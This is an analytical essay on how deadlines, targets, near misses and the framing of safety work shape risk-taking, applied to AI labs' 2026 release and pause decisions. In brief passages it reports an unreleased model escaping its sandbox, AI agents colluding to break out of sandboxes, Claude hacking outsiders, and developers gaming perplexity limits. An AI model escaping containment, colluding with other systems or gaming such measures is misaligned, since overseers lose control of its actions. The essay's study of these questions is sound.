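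A manager who asks which project has the greater upside will choose the ratings project. Over several years, researchers would learn to propose similar projects. Even if every memo were true, the company could still end up with little protection against its most serious risks.

One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar capability. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test and the previous one scored 70, but models as capable as the new one usually score 78. The safety team can then claim credit for about 2 of the 10 points gained. The company could also set aside part of its budget for measures that have no commercial benefit, and judge them only by the harm they might prevent.

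The table below roughly orders common safety measures from those that mostly benefit the developer and its customers to those that mostly benefit other people. The order is a judgement about typical cases. Presenting a measure as a benefit to the company is usually accurate near the top. Near the bottom, a safety lead will more often have to admit the cost and argue that the company should accept it.

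| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training a model to follow instructions** | The developer | Customers, and the developer through sales | From the day of release |
| **Testing for ordinary errors** | The release team, in time | Customers, and the developer through fewer repairs | Within weeks or months |
| **Filtering and monitoring requests** | The developer, on every request, and users whose harmless requests it blocks | Possible victims of misuse, and the developer's reputation | Whenever somebody attempts misuse |
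| **Training a model to refuse harmful requests** | The developer, through lost performance, and users with harmless questions | Possible victims of misuse, and the developer's reputation | Whenever somebody attempts misuse |
| **Testing for dangerous abilities and backdoors** | The release team, in time | Mostly the public | Only if the tests find something and the developer acts on it |
| **Publishing safety research** | The developer that did the research | The public and all developers, including rivals | Often years later |
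| **Delaying a release** | The developer, and customers who have to wait | Users and the public | Only if the developer uses the time to find or repair faults |
| **Withholding a model or restricting access** | The developer, and customers who can't use the model | Mostly the public | For as long as the restriction lasts, though nobody sees the harm it prevents |

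## Deadlines, targets and near misses

A release team usually knows its launch date, its sales target and its rivals' plans long before anyone writes a memo about safety tests. If the team judges every option against those, the memo's wording may do little to change its reference point. Field studies have found more injuries at firms that only just meet a financial target, though cost-cutting may explain this as well as framing does. In experiments, students and NASA staff treated near misses as successes and took more risks afterwards.

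### Falling behind a target

Suppose, as in Case 1, that tests take two weeks and skipping them leads to a four-week repair half the time. One team is five weeks ahead of its launch date and another is three weeks behind. The values below come from the 1992 version of prospect theory, with the launch date as the reference point.

| Team's position | If it tests | If it skips the tests | Value of testing | Value of skipping | Predicted choice |
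|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five weeks ahead** | Three weeks ahead | Even chance of five weeks ahead or one | 2.6 | 2.3 | Test |
| **Three weeks behind** | Five weeks behind | Even chance of three weeks behind or seven | −9.3 | −8.9 | Skip |

The teams face the same tests and the same odds, described in the same words. However, the late team only narrowly prefers to skip its tests. If skipping them instead carried a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 weeks, the theory predicts that even the late team would run them.

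Management researchers reached a similar prediction from a different theory. In the behavioural theory of the firm, which Cyert and March published in 1963, managers compare results with an aspiration level, a standard based on the firm's past results or those of similar firms. When results fall short of that level, managers look for changes and accept more risk. An AI company might base its aspiration level on its last launch or a competitor's.

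Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies showing that results below the aspiration level affected how much risk firms took. Four suggested that firms took more risk as results worsened, and two suggested that they took less. Audia and Greve thought the difference might depend on whether managers worried about the target or about bankruptcy.

A study of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 used factory expansion as the risky decision. When results were below the aspiration level, a further decline made small firms expand less. Large firms, which could survive more bad years, either expanded more or did not react.

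This doesn't mean that a small AI company in trouble will be careful about safety. For a shipbuilder, the cautious choice was to keep its money. An AI company close to bankruptcy might save money by skipping safety tests, which would expose its users to more risk.

*Unfinished business*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 205 studies, found that decision-makers' experience and expertise influenced how firms responded to results below the aspiration level, while pay and incentives became relevant only above it. If that applies to AI companies, changing a manager's bonus may have little effect on how the company responds once a project is behind.

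Gambling to reach a target can also be sensible. Jarecki and Rieskamp, in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, give the example of someone who has to earn at least $100 in five choices. Suppose each choice is between a sure $15 and a 40% chance of $30. The sure option pays more on average, but taking it every time yields only $75. Gambling every time gives a 9% chance of reaching $100.

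A team that will lose a contract if it misses a deadline is in a similar position. It may understand the memo and still skip the tests, because running them guarantees that it will miss the deadline. Somebody would have to renegotiate the deadline to change the team's decision.

*Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that rivalry increases risk-taking and gives people a "promotion focus", meaning that they concentrate on what they could gain. Prospect theory associates gambling with losses, so rivalry may encourage risk-taking for a different reason. A memo about the benefits of testing might not make a team more cautious if the team is already thinking about what it could gain by winning.

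### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

Listed American companies have a public target, the earnings per share that analysts forecast each quarter. When eBay missed its forecast by one cent for the last quarter of 2004, its share price fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined whether firms that just meet such forecasts injure more of their workers.

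Caskey and Ozel matched the injury records OSHA collected from individual worksites between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' accounts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly worksite records. The researchers were most interested in firms that met the earnings forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents, since these were the most likely to have strained to reach it.

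The median worksite in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the other firms. After accounting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the increase at roughly 12%. In a workforce of 1,000, that would mean about four extra injuries a year.

Heavier workloads and cuts to safety spending both seem to have contributed to the injuries. Firms that just met their forecasts had more injuries when output per employee was higher, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. They also had more injuries when they cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision. The accounts don't list safety spending separately, so the evidence that it was cut is indirect.

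The injuries seem more likely to have come from the cuts and faster work that let firms meet their forecasts than from how managers framed a miss. If managers saw a missed forecast as a loss and gambled with safety to avoid it, one would expect high injury rates at firms that narrowly missed too, since many of them must also have been behind and tempted to gamble. But firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just met them.

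Cost-cutting is therefore a serious alternative explanation. Cutting training raises profits this quarter, while the cost of injuries comes later and falls largely on workers. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a 2021 study in which firms that barely met their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit "wage theft", such as refusing to pay for overtime. Wage theft mainly saves money at workers' expense and doesn't require a special attitude to risk.

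Caskey and Ozel think that managers and workers overlook safety while trying to meet the target. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6% lower where unions were strong and about 5% lower in states where injuries raised insurance premiums more. Firms that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record, also had fewer injuries. Managers may have been more aware of the danger under these conditions, but injuries were also more expensive, so a manager who deliberately weighed the costs would have responded the same way.

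Hurried workers may also make more mistakes without choosing to take any risk. Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023), in *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, surveyed 176 American workers twice, a month apart. Those under more pressure to produce reported more lapses of memory and attention, and people with more lapses reported more injuries. The link between pressure and lapses was stronger where workers thought their colleagues feared losing valued features of their jobs. The survey can't establish what caused what, but describing a warning better won't help an engineer who overlooks it.

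Outside attention may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and managers who were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts who set a demanding target may also notice when a firm neglects its workers. AI companies could benefit from outsiders who ask about safety tests as often as launch dates.

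### Delays that lead to more delays

Research on schedule pressure comes mostly from construction. *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk-taking* (Leemann, 2016) describes a study by Nepal and colleagues in which builders under pressure did more work out of sequence and produced more defects. Moderate pressure made them more efficient, but too much made them less productive.

Leemann also describes a computer model by Han and colleagues in which a delay puts pressure on workers, who then make errors, and correcting the errors causes further delay. If each week of delay led to errors that took a third of a week to correct, a one-week delay would grow to a week and a half.

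A company could start the same cycle by adding two weeks of safety tests without moving the launch date. The engineers would have to do the remaining work faster and might introduce new faults. A safety lead who persuades the company to add the tests should therefore also ask for a later launch date.

### Why a narrow escape feels like success

Suppose a company releases a model that could show customers each other's records, but an unrelated update removes the fault before anyone triggers it. This is a near miss, because only luck prevented the harm. The team might conclude that its release process is flawed, or that everything went fine.

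Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people tend to take comfort from near misses. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

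In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not, because the situation felt less dangerous to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An engineer might therefore keep reporting a 10% chance of failure but worry less about it after every lucky release.

People who survive a risk do learn something from it, so feeling safer is not always a mistake. A simple calculation shows when it is. Suppose a team thinks its release process is equally likely to be sound or risky, with these invented odds:

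| Result of a release | Sound process | Risky process |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious failure** | 1% | 10% |
| **Near miss** | 3% | 30% |
| **No problem** | 96% | 60% |

Before the release, the team should put the chance of a serious failure at 5.5%. If the release causes no problem, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate for the next release to 4.5%. If it ends in a near miss, the estimate should rise to 9.2%, because near misses are ten times as common under the risky process. A team that counts the near miss as a success will instead lower its estimate to 4.5%, about half of what it should be.

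How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. In later experiments by the same group, people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and across levels of expertise. Dillon's *Close encounters* also explains that the nature of a near miss affects how people respond to the next threat.

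A safety lead can choose how to frame a near miss. "The update removed the fault before it affected any customers" and "For nine days, any customer could have opened another's medical records" may both be true of the same incident. The second is more likely to make the team test the next model, but it also gives facts that the first doesn't.

Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) tested near misses together with gain and loss wording in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*. They found that people who had previously had a near miss chose safer responses to a security problem when the options were described as gains. This seems to contradict Dillon and Tinsley, unless participants remembered the near miss as something that almost went badly wrong. If the result holds up, presenting safety work as a benefit may work best on a team that has recently had a near miss.

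False alarms may not make people as careless as some fear. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and struck North Carolina. They found no evidence that this false alarm made people less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Engineers who delay a release for tests that find nothing may likewise remain willing to heed later warnings, although a memo has less authority than an evacuation order.

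General messages about safety can also help people recognize near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk made participants examine near misses more critically.

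This is some of the most encouraging evidence for safety messages, since the participants included people who run dangerous projects. But the studies measured how people judged an event, and a manager who judges a near miss harshly on a questionnaire may still go ahead with a launch. The messages also stressed caution and responsibility, so the studies don't show that presenting safety as a benefit would work as well.

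### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

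In 1989 Glen Whyte, a management scholar, used prospect theory to explain NASA's decision to launch. The agency had already postponed several times, and another delay was a sure loss. Launching offered a chance to avoid that loss at the risk of a far greater one. Whyte added that group discussion tends to strengthen whatever most members already favour.

In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept O-ring damage as normal before the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, all of which returned safely, and the two organizations in effect treated these near misses as successes. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

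Whyte's account has a weakness, because prospect theory predicts that people will avoid a rare disaster if they take it seriously. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Managers who believed the lower figure would hardly have felt that they were gambling. Vaughan's account explains how they became so confident, but it explains less fully why they overruled the engineers who warned of the danger that evening. Both accounts may be partly right, since the safe flights could have made the danger easy to dismiss and the delays could have given managers a motive to dismiss it.

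A company could tell the two explanations apart using records of many releases, but not from a single launch. If loss framing is responsible, teams should skip more tests when they are late, even on a new product with no history of near misses, and stop doing so when the deadline is extended. If normalization is responsible, they should skip more tests after each near miss, even when they are ahead of schedule. The company should also ask people both how worried they feel and how likely they think a failure is, since the two can change separately.

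### How much wording would have to achieve

A rough calculation shows how wording compares with these pressures. Suppose a company skips its safety tests before 40 of every 100 releases, one in ten untested releases has a serious fault, and the tests catch every fault. The company can then expect four serious faults per 100 releases. If deadlines raise the number of faults by 12%, the same as the increase in injuries that Caskey and Ozel found, the company must be skipping tests before about 45 releases. Better wording would cancel that increase if it changed about five decisions in 100 from skipping the tests to running them.

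A memo can only affect decisions that are still open. If all 100 releases were open, the wording would need to change only five decisions in 100, well below the average of about 22 in laboratory studies. If executives have already promised a date for 75 of the releases, all five changes have to come from the other 25. The wording would then need an effect of 20 percentage points, nearly as large as the laboratory average. It would also need to have that effect on decisions with real money at stake and odds at which prospect theory predicts little or no effect.

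If deadlines raised the number of faults by 25% instead, the wording would need an effect of 40 points, nearly twice the laboratory average. The company would probably achieve more by leaving the launch date open until the tests are finished.

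## How AI labs present safety work and decide on releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their schedules for safety reasons in 2026, and both have since drawn attention to what they gave up by doing so. At other times they describe safety as a commercial strength, a duty or a condition of release. Little evidence suggests that the wording caused any of the delays. New information about the models better explains some of the delays, and staff pressure and competition probably mattered too. Practitioners who ask product teams to reduce risks say that launch incentives and their own lack of authority make this harder.

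### Safety as a strength, a duty, a condition and a cost

Anthropic tells the public that safety can be good for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Dario Amodei on recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become "much more interested" in the practice.

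A rival that hears this learns that the practice attracts recruits, so it is responding to more than wording. The method can only spread practices that candidates know and care about, and few people would choose an employer because it searches for hidden backdoors. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would exaggerate the practice's importance. Amodei is also describing the success of his own strategy, and the rivals may have had other reasons to change.

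The commercial case for safety can become an argument for moving faster. In October 2026 Amodei replied publicly to a critic, Nathan Calvin, and argued that the race to the top works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply and Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place". An engineer who accepts that reasoning could decide that shipping early is a safety measure.

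Mowshowitz objects that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Spreading the best current safety practices may be worth some extra speed if they are enough to keep advanced AI safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they are far from enough.

Anthropic also describes its safety choices as sacrifices. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". In the reply to Calvin, he listed choices he called "very costly to us commercially", including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, delaying a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

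AI companies have a good reason to stress the costs of safety work in public. A company that cared only about profit would be less likely to give up sales for safety, so the sacrifice makes its stated concern more believable. Regulators and job candidates are reading about a sacrifice that others have already made, but a release team that reads "this will be very costly to us" still has to make it. A message that persuades outsiders may therefore discourage engineers. Public statements are also poor evidence of what engineers hear from their managers.

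OpenAI often presents safety as a duty. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) refers to a "responsibility" to guide AI's power towards broad and lasting benefit. A year later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called human control "the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. A duty that supports both building and limiting AI does little to help a team decide whether to spend two more weeks on tests.

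The companies also make safety a condition of release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and use a biological or chemical weapon. The developer treats that capability as an intolerable risk unless sufficient safeguards are in place. OpenAI has also called for shared standards, including on "when development should slow or stop".

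If safety tests are a condition of release, the team has to schedule them and no longer debates whether they are worth $2 million. It must still judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a favourable label such as "95% effective" can affect that judgement.

Some definitions of risk include benefits, while others cover only harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people.

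An AI company could weigh a lost customer against an injured user under the general standard, but the safety standard doesn't count a lost customer as a risk. A company that adopts the safety definition therefore rules out some commercial arguments for and against testing from the start. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices in frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

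In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by training models carefully, testing their safeguards and holding a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. His account describes safety work more accurately than the gambles in most framing experiments, where participants can accept or avoid the odds but not change them.

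Telling engineers that safety depends on their choices may make a warning more persuasive, since warnings seem to work best on people who feel able to prevent the harm. But it could also make engineers overconfident if some dangers remain however carefully they work. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

### The proposal for shared limits

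Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November 2026 and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before going beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

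OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. To see why, suppose the two-week delay in the release example loses the company $2 million because a rival keeps selling. If the rival delays too, the company loses only $0.5 million. If the company ships while its rival tests, it takes $1.5 million of the rival's sales. A serious fault would still make the company lose everything it would have earned.

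| The company's average earnings | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | $19.5 million | $18.0 million |
| **It ships, with a 10% chance of a fault** | $19.4 million | $18.0 million |
| **It ships, with a 5% chance of a fault** | $20.4 million | $19.0 million |

With a 10% chance of a fault, the company is never worse off testing than shipping, and it does best if both companies test. With a 5% chance, it earns more by shipping than by testing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both ship and earn $19 million each, although each would have earned $19.5 million if both had tested.

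Rewording the memo can't solve this problem, because engineers who ship in the 5% case have understood the figures correctly. An agreement could solve it if each company can check that the other is complying. It would also improve the honest version of the cost presentation by cutting the cost of the tests from $2 million to $0.5 million. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI doesn't say in its post who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also doesn't say where the first limit should be.

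OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure how badly it predicts with a quantity called loss. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

> loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
>
> perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 50% and the next word 12.5%. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

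OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but arguing that the urgency of setting shared safety measures outweighs the concern. A safety lead could do the same in a release memo by stating the downside and then explaining why it is worth accepting.

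On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes the drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

One problem with limiting models by their loss is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets better at tasks such as coding through rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

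Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

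Kaplan might have a commercial reason to object, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project also concluded that developers could game the measure (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). For example, developers could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be useful, though less so than other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

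The dispute suggests a problem for any company that measures safety with a number. A developer might stay just under a perplexity limit by moving its effort, and its risks, to a stage of training that the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Neither company proposes to stop altogether. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

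Amodei and Lifland disagree about how China would respond and how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Each side can describe its policy as the safe one, but doing so doesn't help settle either question.

### What practitioners say about persuading product teams

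Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they handled the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as products that work worse for some groups. Ethicists and social scientists often raised these risks from outside the product team, and then had to persuade the engineers and managers who controlled the product to address them.

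One research scientist said that a product team may agree that a safety measure is a good idea and still turn it down because "it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". An ethics analyst said that safety work is "not revenue generating" and that product teams "just want to launch the product". Researchers had a similar problem, because their employers rewarded them for publishing papers.

Suppose the team in the release example gets a bonus for launching by 1 March. The sentence presenting the tests as a benefit, "Two more weeks of safety tests will secure $18 million", describes a gain for the company, but the delay would lose the team its bonus. The team may believe the sentence and still launch without the extra tests. If a safety lead could get the bonus to depend on how the model performs in its first three months of use, the team would have its own reason to run the tests.

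Some arguments at least helped practitioners start the conversation. One product manager used the company's published AI principles as a "jumping off point" for identifying risks. This resembles the appeals to a company's mission that worked well with managers on other social issues. But practitioners found the principles too abstract to show whose interests should come first.

Another product manager said that sociologists think about harm, "whereas engineers often think of it in the failure perspective". That suggests describing a risk to engineers as a way for the product to fail. Rismani and colleagues asked the practitioners about a method that does this, failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. The team lists what could go wrong and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it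 is, and how likely it is to escape detection. It then multiplies the scores:

> risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose a fault that exposes medical records scores 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to 144. A fault that crashes the program at start-up scores 4, 5 and 1, which multiply to 20. The team would deal with the records fault first, although the crash is more likely. The method could therefore help with colleagues who ignore rare failures, but it could also mislead them about the worst ones. A catastrophe that scores 10, 1 and 2 also gets 20, so the team would give it the same priority as the crash.

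Rismani and colleagues concluded that such methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The practitioners had only about 15 minutes with each method and gave first impressions. The study can't show whether product teams accept more safety measures when somebody describes a harm as a failure.

Participants at four of the six companies had formal ethics review, but where teams could opt out, it covered only some products. People who assess part of a system may also lack the authority to act on what they find. Others weren't sure who was responsible, and a programme manager described teams that asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" When a repair might take months or years, whether it happened depended on the product team's priorities and resources.

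Wording probably matters most where safety review is voluntary, because someone has to choose it each time. In the trial with American worksites, sending any brochure raised requests for a free safety visit. A company that makes review compulsory doesn't need to advertise it, though reviewers may still need to persuade teams to act on the results.

These interviews took place in mid-2022, and most of the companies were large multinationals. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, so the study mostly records how safety advocates see product teams. The teams might say that some of the recommendations were vague or not worth the delay. The interviews also covered social and ethical risks, and engineers may worry more about a model that helps hackers than one that offends users. Still, an earlier study of eight participants cited by Rismani and colleagues also found that a lack of incentives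 and the pace of development made safety methods hard to adopt.

Some people who build AI already want more caution than their employers have shown. Constantin notes that 1,134 staff of OpenAI and other companies called for common rules in July 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that employees had resigned from OpenAI and that former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. A company with many such employees may gain more from letting the people who wrote its safety memos delay a release than from rewording the memos.

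### Three delays and a withdrawn promise

Three decisions from 2026 show how companies act when safety and speed conflict.

| Decision | What the company knew | How it described the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations (April)** | The model was much better at hacking than earlier ones | As a way to let defenders secure their software, and later as a commercial sacrifice |
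| **OpenAI paused its most advanced training (August)** | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company ran it | As a response to security and alignment concerns, and later as a competitive cost |
| **Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (November)** | Its alignment and security fell short of the standard it wanted for the next model | As holding itself to a higher standard, at a substantial cost |

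The companies' leaders announced or defended all three decisions. A memo to engineers could have influenced the decisions only indirectly, for instance by prompting engineers to find the evidence that the leaders acted on.

Better information is the simplest explanation for the Mythos restriction. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic seems to have responded similarly to information about biological weapons. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company has strong safeguards against biological weapons because trial results were worrying and it had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

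In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The safeguards had a commercial benefit because they helped turn a model that Anthropic had withheld into one it could sell. An engineer who worked on them could truthfully say that they helped make the release possible.

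That doesn't show that the prospect of sales persuaded anyone to build the safeguards. Anthropic may have wanted them for their own sake, or it may have been eager to sell the model and accepted them as a condition of selling it. The two months also gave defenders time to repair their software, which would have made a general release less dangerous even with weaker safeguards. Amodei accepts that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every choice on the list of sacrifices. Mowshowitz doesn't believe that any of these choices was a scheme, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

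OpenAI's pause also followed new information. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the escape. Harrison Dupré (2026) adds in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was also slowing releases. According to Constantin, the November post dates a pause to September, so OpenAI may have paused twice or extended the first pause.

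By September, OpenAI faced other pressures. Siddiqui links its caution to the resignations, the former researchers' warnings and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of sandboxes. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, which fits the view that companies are reluctant to pause alone because they fear falling behind.

OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position can use the chips freed by a pause to serve paying customers, so the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than the phrase "at a real competitive cost" suggests. But the shortage is a weak explanation for the original decision to pause, because Siddiqui reported the shortage more than three weeks after Heath reported the pause.

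According to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This delay is harder to explain by new information, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Earlier incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders may still have influenced the company's standards.

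If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay used up about half of its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects the company's lead to be less than a month when it matters most. A delay of the same length would then let a rival overtake it. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If so, the delay would be an early, small example of a long-standing plan.

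Anthropic's political aims may also have contributed to the delay. Amodei announced it in the same essay as five principles for AI legislation, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented the delay as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. A company that calls for laws that would slow its rivals is more convincing if it has slowed down itself. Anthropic had also recently filed to sell shares to the public. That doesn't clearly explain the delay, because investors may want fewer accidents but also want new products.

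The announcement uses moral language about holding the company to a higher standard, but Amodei published it after Anthropic had decided. Finding out whether that language changed anyone's mind would require knowing what arguments managers heard in the meetings before the decision.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, alongside the delay, Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. With such a rule, nobody has to win an argument for each delay.

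A company can also withdraw a rule when competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about a model's risks. Calvin criticized the third version of the policy for dropping that promise, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Competition is a plausible reason for the change. In the example with two companies and a 5% chance of a fault, a company that has promised to test regardless of what its rival does earns $18 million when the rival ships, but would earn $19 million by shipping too. The November delay shows that Anthropic could still slow down without the promise. But outsiders can no longer count on it to, and a manager who wants to ship no longer has to justify breaking a promise.

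Public cases like these make companies look more cautious than they are. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, but nobody announces that a team skipped a test and nothing went wrong. Suppose safety and speed conflict in 30 decisions, and companies delay the model in 10 and skip the tests in 20. If the public hears about all 10 delays but only two of the skipped tests, companies will seem to choose safety 83% of the time, although they actually choose it a third of the time.

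Written records made before each release decision would make a lab's stated reasons easier to check. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that people increasingly decide on releases under time pressure, and that they may rely on AI-generated documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument.

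Barrett and colleagues propose that each decision-maker sign a statement saying that they understand the decision, the system and the case for its safety. They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Colleagues or auditors could then test whether the decision-maker can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers were able to apply the method to an imaginary robotics company, but they haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

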